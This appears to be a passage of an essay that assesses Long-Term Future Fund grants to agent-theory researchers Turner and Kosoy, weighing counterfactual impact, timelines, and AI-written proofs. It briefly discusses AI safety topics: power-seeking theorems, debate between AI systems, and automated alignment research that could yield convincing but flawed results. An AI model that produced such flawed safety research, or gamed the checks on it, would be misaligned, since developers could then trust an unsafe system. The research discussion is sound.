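A grant deserves credit only for what it changed. Turner was already a doctoral student with a teaching assistantship, so he would probably have written a thesis on AI safety without the fund. The early grants mostly gave him more time for research. For example, using invented numbers, if he worked 50 hours a week and teaching took up 20 of them, dropping the teaching would have raised his research time from 30 hours a week to 50. Research that would have taken 20 months would then have taken 12.

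The dates also limit how much credit the fund can take. The first version of Turner's paper on power-seeking is from 2019, and the fund made its grant for research on power-seeking in January 2020. Only his first grant, which was for other topics, came early enough to help. Kosoy and Appel also began publishing infra-Bayesianism before Kosoy's first grant. In both cases, the fund helped a researcher develop an existing idea.

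This may have been a sensible way to choose. Sempere found that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied for did significantly better than others. He noted the drawback that people must first work for free to show what they can do. Choosing this way also meant that the fund took less risk on Kosoy and Turner than their abstract research might suggest, and had less influence on whether the ideas appeared at all.

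Kosoy's second grant is harder to assess because MIRI paid half of her two-year stipend, and at least three things could have happened if the fund had refused.

| Without the fund's $100,000 | Research the grant added | Effect of the grant on MIRI's budget |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI pays the whole stipend | None | $100,000 more for other work |
| Kosoy does research half-time on MIRI's share | One year | None |
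| Kosoy returns to software engineering | Two years | $100,000 less for other work |

If MIRI would have paid for everything, the fund in effect gave MIRI $100,000 to spend on something else. In the other two cases, each extra year of Kosoy's research cost the two funders $100,000 between them. MIRI was willing to pay half, so it is less likely that she would have left research altogether. The first grant, in November 2020, probably made more difference. Kosoy had much larger funders by 2026, but Bergal recalls that few funders were making small grants to individuals when the fund began doing so.

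Without the $220,000 grant, Turner would probably have taken a well-paid job. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund cites his private-sector earning potential as one reason for the high stipend. The grant added a full year of safety research if that job would have been writing ordinary commercial software, but if it would have been safety research at an AI company, the grant mainly let him choose his own topic.

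### Papers per dollar

Turner's four agent theory grants came to $121,500, or about $61,000 for each of his two main papers on power-seeking. The real cost of the papers was higher, because this leaves out what his university and his Berkeley fellowship paid. Kosoy's stipend for the two years from April 2023 was about $200,000, including MIRI's half. If it paid for her thesis and the two 2025 papers, each cost about $67,000.

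The two figures are close, but they are of very little help in judging which research was the better use of money. Sempere had the same problem when he evaluated the grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. He calculated that the fund had paid about 7 cents per view, or about 30 cents after allowing for Miles's other income. Either price seemed very cheap, but he thought the grant's value depended mainly on whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change in society. Papers per dollar are even less informative, because one correct, useful theorem can be worth more than a dozen unneeded papers.

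Citations are better evidence of how widely work has spread than of how much it has helped. They seem to favour Turner, whose work has spread further beyond his own circle than Kosoy's has, but Thorstad's criticism of Turner adds as much to a citation count as an endorsement would. If Habryka is right that people read too much into the theorems, some of the citations are even evidence of harm. Difficult mathematics is also likely to have a narrow circle of readers, whether or not it is valuable.

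### From theorems to steering vectors

The fund had backed Turner as a person, so it's fair to count his later work when judging the grants. By 2023 he had moved from proving theorems to studying trained networks, and most of the fund's money for him and his team went to that research.

The theory grants seem to have produced value through the researcher's later career. The credit they deserve depends on how much they raised the chance that he would do the later work. Suppose that work is worth $1 million to a donor after subtracting its own cost. If the grants raised the chance by 10 percentage points, they deserve $100,000 of credit, which is less than the $121,500 the fund spent on them. If they raised it by 20 points, they deserve $200,000 and were worthwhile even if the theorems had no value.

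The two phases are plausibly linked. Turner's doubts about the theorems led him to ask how rewards affect a network during training, which is the subject of shard theory. The grants also gave him time to build a reputation, and the fund's managers knew and trusted him when he applied for the larger sums.

On the other hand, Turner wishes he had stopped working on the theorems sooner. The grants made it easier to continue, which may have delayed his move to trained networks. If so, the fund should get less credit for his later work, or even negative credit. He might have changed direction earlier if the fund had pressed Ngo's objection to optimal policies when it renewed his funding.

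The later work may also be worth less than it seems. Managers worried that better steering could make AI systems more profitable and speed up the development of more powerful ones. Zhang and colleagues also report that by early 2024 the fund had become stricter about the kind of interpretability research that Turner's $220,000 grant partly covered, because other funders now supported it. Turner had moved from a field with few funders to one with many, where someone else was more likely to do or pay for the same work. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund credits the grant with one paper so far and notes that results usually take time.

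The early grants probably helped Turner's career, but he was already well on his way into alignment research, and they are unlikely to have made most of the difference. Career benefits are a weaker justification for Kosoy's grants, because she has stayed with the same research programme throughout. The value of her grants has to come mainly from the theory itself or from people who learn it from her.

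Turner's success alone is also a poor test of the grants, since people remember him because his later work attracted attention. A proper test would compare the later careers of everyone the fund paid to do or learn agent theory, including Shimi, Reber and Eziz, with those of similar applicants it turned down. The fund had the applications and many of the progress reports, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

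## Does a long payoff horizon make sense if powerful AI may be near?

Slow theory can be worth paying for even if powerful AI will probably arrive first, because the research is cheap and a useful theory might be worth a great deal. A simple formula gives the expected value of a research programme:

value = T × R × A × V

T is the chance that the researchers finish before powerful AI arrives. R is the chance that the finished theory is correct and relevant to the systems people build. A is the chance that developers then adopt it, and V is the value of that adoption. Halving any of the four halves the result.

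### A fifteen-year programme

A programme that began in late 2020 and needed fifteen years would finish in late 2035. In July 2026, about 1,900 forecasters on the forecasting website Metaculus put the first general AI system in October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in June 2026, gives a much later date. Its median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, expected this around 2050. The expert's two figures together imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

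The two forecasts concern different events, so both dates could be right. Metaculus asked about the first general AI system, while the institute asked when a panel would agree that AI outperforms a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A safety theory might still be useful after either event.

The following estimates of T assume that the yearly chance of AI arriving stays constant and that the Metaculus date marks an even chance. The Metaculus forecast then gives about an 11% chance each year and a T of about 35%. The institute's forecast gives about 2% a year and a T of about 82%, close to the 85% that Cotra's forecast would have given in 2020.

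At $100,000 a year, about what Kosoy received, the programme costs $1.5 million. With invented values of 10% for R and 20% for A, it breaks even if V is $214 million under the Metaculus forecast, or $91 million under the institute's. A funder deciding in 2026 whether to continue should count only the remaining $900,000, which lowers these thresholds to about $129 million and $55 million. V covers only what the theory adds to the safety methods developers would have used anyway. That addition might be worth close to nothing, even though preventing a catastrophe would be worth far more than these thresholds.

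| Factor | Low estimate | High estimate | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, finished in time | 35% | 82% | 2.3 |
| R, correct and relevant | 2% | 30% | 15 |
| A, adopted | 5% | 50% | 10 |

The ranges for R and A are guesses, but a sceptic and an enthusiast could easily disagree by that much. Relevance therefore affects the answer most of the three chances, and V is even harder to estimate. Timing matters more for a slower programme. If the theory needed thirty years, T would be 7% under one forecast and 60% under the other. Timing would also matter most to somebody nearly sure that powerful AI would arrive before 2030.

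### Is late theory wasted?

In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, the agent theorist Gillen writes that he thinks this research, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, comes soon. He thinks delaying or stopping the race towards it is generally more important. He is continuing with the theory anyway, partly because he sees value in gradually working out what people will need to know.

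Charbel-Raphaël was more pessimistic in a comment on Nesov's *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), estimating that short timelines make such research about ten times less useful. He argued that if powerful AI is months or a few years away, time spent on deep theory is taken from experiments on existing systems or policy work. In the example above, a tenfold cut would lower T from 82% to 8%, a far bigger drop than the Metaculus forecast implies. This argument is strongest for researchers who could do either kind of work well. Turner's move to steering vectors showed that he could, but a good mathematician may be a mediocre experimenter.

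David Manheim, whom Habryka had backed for research on the structure of AI risk, disagreed. He replied that superintelligence might still be a long way off even if something close to AGI arrives soon, and that aligning the earlier system won't necessarily make the later one safe. He thinks people undervalue research that would pay off in slower scenarios because they treat the most likely outcome as certain. This is a good reason to keep funding some slow research, but it applies equally to any slow safety research, so a funder still needs a reason to believe that agent theory in particular is relevant.

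### Handing unfinished theory to AI

Nesov argues that an unfinished theory can still be useful. If AI systems become able to do alignment research, even a very incomplete research agenda could direct them. Without one, people would have to rely more on the systems' own judgement about what to work on. He thinks this matters especially for agent foundations and decision theory, which have little prospect of practical use for decades if people do all the work.

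In the formula, T then becomes the chance of making enough progress to give useful directions, which could be quite high. A becomes the main difficulty. Nikola Jurkovic replied that AI agents will probably pursue a line of research only if the leaders of AI companies respect it, so theorists should work on their credibility now. Wentworth disagreed because outside researchers can direct the best public models themselves. Thane Ruthenis doubted that they would always be able to. Companies might stop selling their best models once those became too useful for cyberattacks, and if progress sped up, a 90-day delay could leave outsiders with much weaker systems.

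Ruthenis's worry looks more justified in 2026. Resolution, a new alignment research non-profit, expects some of the most advanced models to stay out of general use for significant periods. It thinks outsiders may need good security to get access, which a mathematician working alone on a $100,000 stipend could hardly provide.

A flawed agenda could also do harm. Charbel-Raphaël feared that it would entrench bad ideas in the AI researchers' work, and suspected theorists of looking for reasons to carry on. Turner's experience supports the first concern. If he had been able to give his 2021 agenda to a thousand AI researchers, they might have proved many more theorems about optimal policies before he concluded that he had misunderstood rewards.

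People might not notice such a mistake. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) describes how automated research could produce convincing results with critical errors, even if no system is trying to sabotage the work. Developers would then trust a dangerous system because the research seemed to show that it was safe. Bowkis and colleagues think the risk comes from "fuzzy" tasks, where neither people nor AI agents can reliably check the answer.

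Automated research already works on better-defined problems. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and warns that its results may not extend to open-ended research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith suggests first automating the work that experiments or formal methods can check, then using the results to help automate conceptual research safely. Agent theory includes both kinds of work, because a computer can check its proofs but not whether its definitions suit real systems.

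### Can tests on current models replace theory?

Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, thinks theory is needed because the behaviour of current models may not carry over to superintelligence. He told 80,000 Hours, which runs a podcast on AI risk, that he expects something like a phase shift when systems pass human level, and that all existing data come from before it. He disagreed about this with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, when both worked at OpenAI around 2018. Amodei expected a model trained on good behaviour to keep behaving well as it grew.

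Irving's example of the danger is Sparrow, a DeepMind model from about 2022. Its developers had trained it mainly to answer factual questions, and it was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. When they trained it to write poetry as well, its answers remained inoffensive, but it readily wrote racist poems. Irving accepts that later models might generalise better, but doesn't think anyone should count on it.

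Another example is debate, a proposed safety method in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge. In experiments with human debaters, some won with long, complicated arguments that contained a flaw neither side could find. Researchers can't test this well with current models, because the models' accuracy drops sharply after a few exchanges, whereas people can argue for hours. A theorist can instead model much stronger debaters and ask whether the honest side would win.

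Irving argues convincingly that experiments leave a gap, but a theorem may not fill it, because its assumptions about superintelligence can be wrong in the same way as an extrapolation from tests. He also concedes that nobody can yet prove, even in a toy setting, that methods for having AI systems supervise one another work at scale.

Some of the most useful results may be negative. Reed, who conducted the interview, points out in a summary that proving that a safety method faces a fundamental obstacle could justify slowing down. Like deconfusion, such a result can help long before anyone has a complete theory.

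### Machine-written proofs

The evidence that AI can do difficult mathematics became much stronger in 2026. In the First Proof test, eleven researchers took ten lemmas, or intermediate results, from their own unpublished papers and gave everyone a week to prove them using AI. Five of the proofs from an OpenAI model appeared correct, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*.

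In May, OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős. That summer, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported that an internal version of GPT-6 Astra had solved or made substantial progress on ten long-standing problems. Anthropic and Google have also reported advances, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's statement that the tokens needed to find the ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then translated each argument into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Simon Willison (2026) reads the $2,000 as the cost per problem, or $20,000 for all ten. Either sum is less than Turner's first grant.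 But Willison notes that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it tried and failed to solve, so the real price of a theorem is unknown.

AI tools are already useful in learning theory, the branch of mathematics closest to Kosoy's recent papers. Kearns and Roth (2026), in *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research*, report that AI can develop a rigorous proof from a high-level sketch. However, Pixton (2026), in *LLMs in math 2026*, thinks language models only began to improve his understanding of mathematics on balance this year, and he still considers the effect fairly small. He finds them most straightforwardly useful for writing code to calculate examples.

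### What agent theorists report

The clearest case of AI advancing a programme that the Long-Term Future Fund had paid for is Kosoy and Pathak's improved algorithm for robust bandits, which Astra found from their notes. Other researchers have had mixed results. In the online discussion *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a colleague of David Lorell's, apparently Wentworth, calls language models "Google Search Plus Plus". In the colleague's experience, they were good at finding known facts and had sped up coding dramatically, but were almost always useless for anything new. According to a later reply, it was still too early to judge two newer models, Fable and Sol.

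Lorell and Wentworth had once believed they could prove that whenever a good natural latent involves some randomness, there is also a good one that doesn't, with at most 9 times the total error. Gillen and Alfred Harwood, one of the fund's grantees, found a flaw in the argument. Lorell later spent about a month getting language models to produce a new proof in Lean, which he announced in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*.

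The new proof gave a C of 1,771. If the random latent has an error of 0.001 bits, the theorem allows the other latent an error of almost 1.8 bits. That is more than the uncertainty about a coin toss, so the bound is practically useless. Other people, also using AI, soon reduced C to 698, then 96, then less than 7, which brings the allowed error below 0.007 bits. A separate computer calculation indicated that C can't be as low as 2.

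Lorell had not studied the details of his proof closely, which he considered both a drawback and an advantage of having a computer check it. Another researcher had independently written the conjecture in Lean without AI, and connected Lorell's proof to that version. This is good evidence that the proof establishes the intended statement.

A contributor who extended the theorem to more than two observations had checked the definitions and was happy with them, but later noticed that his result covered a weaker kind of natural latent than he had intended. Lean could not have detected the mistake, because the proof of the wrong statement was valid. One participant also admitted using a lot of tokens on the problem without thinking it particularly important for the wider research on natural abstraction.

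AI is also helping newcomers. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), a project on how people fail to cooperate with their future selves, used substantial AI assistance for its mathematics. Ngo, the fund's sceptic about mathematical formalisms, mentored the project. Gillen says he and his colleagues joined Resolution partly to try to speed up their research with AI, but he isn't sure how much it will help.

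### Is proof the bottleneck?

Faster proofs shorten a programme only to the extent that its time is spent on proofs. In the example, nine years of work remain in late 2026. If half of that work is proof and AI does it ten times faster, the remaining time falls to about five years and T rises from 35% to about 55% under the Metaculus forecast. If proof is a fifth of the work, the same speedup leaves more than seven years and T is about 42%.

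For much of agent theory, the smaller gain seems more realistic. Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI systems don't yet have the judgement of the best human researchers. According to Anthropic (2026), the First Proof team similarly said that most research consists of working out what the question is. Turner's critics mostly accepted his proofs but objected to how he counted goals or what he assumed about rewards. Shimi's work on goal-directedness had no agreed definition to prove anything from.

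Kosoy's recent work is better suited to automation because her definition of regret leaves precise questions to answer. Her broader alignment proposal still needs a definition of "agent" that can be used to identify the user, and checking proofs won't show whether she has found one.

Using many AI systems as researchers may not help much in finding the right definitions if each new idea depends on the last. In *A note about differential technological development*, Soares argues that the bottleneck in alignment is work that has to be done in sequence. AI could still help by finding counterexamples quickly, so that a theorist abandons a bad definition after a week instead of a year.

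### Where funders are putting their money

The Long-Term Future Fund closed without taking a public position on theory with a distant payoff. *Closing the LTFF* says the managers will distribute their share of the remaining money mainly through Lightcone Commons, a grantmaking scheme that Habryka started. Its evaluators rank projects, and donors choose which evaluators to follow. The scheme has imported almost all of the fund's applications that it had permission to import, so a theorist who applied to the fund may still get money if an evaluator is enthusiastic. Habryka and Parikh plan to take part in the first round, which is expected to give out $15 million to $25 million.

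The fund's successor also accepts applications from individuals and expects most of its grants to achieve little. But its main aim is to help new organisations start before a large increase in donations arrives. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* cites an argument that the next 12 to 18 months will matter disproportionately. A mathematician with a ten-year plan could apply, but the fund is not mainly aimed at such applicants.

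The British agency ARIA, one of the later funders of Kosoy's programme, has shifted towards work that could be used sooner. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency refocused the programme of that name in May 2026 on mathematical tools and cybersecurity because AI was advancing so quickly.

Coefficient Giving has made a much larger bet on theory. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The full grant is more than four times what the Long-Term Future Fund gave away in its lifetime, and it was confirmed only six weeks after the first conversation. Part of the money will support agent foundations, since Resolution's new team includes Gillen, Demski, Garrabrant and two others. The announcement doesn't give the team's share.

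Coefficient Giving is funding efforts to speed up theoretical research, as well as the research itself. Resolution plans to spend heavily on automating research and hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, because its founders think superintelligence may be only a few years away. They are not confident that automated research will work in time.
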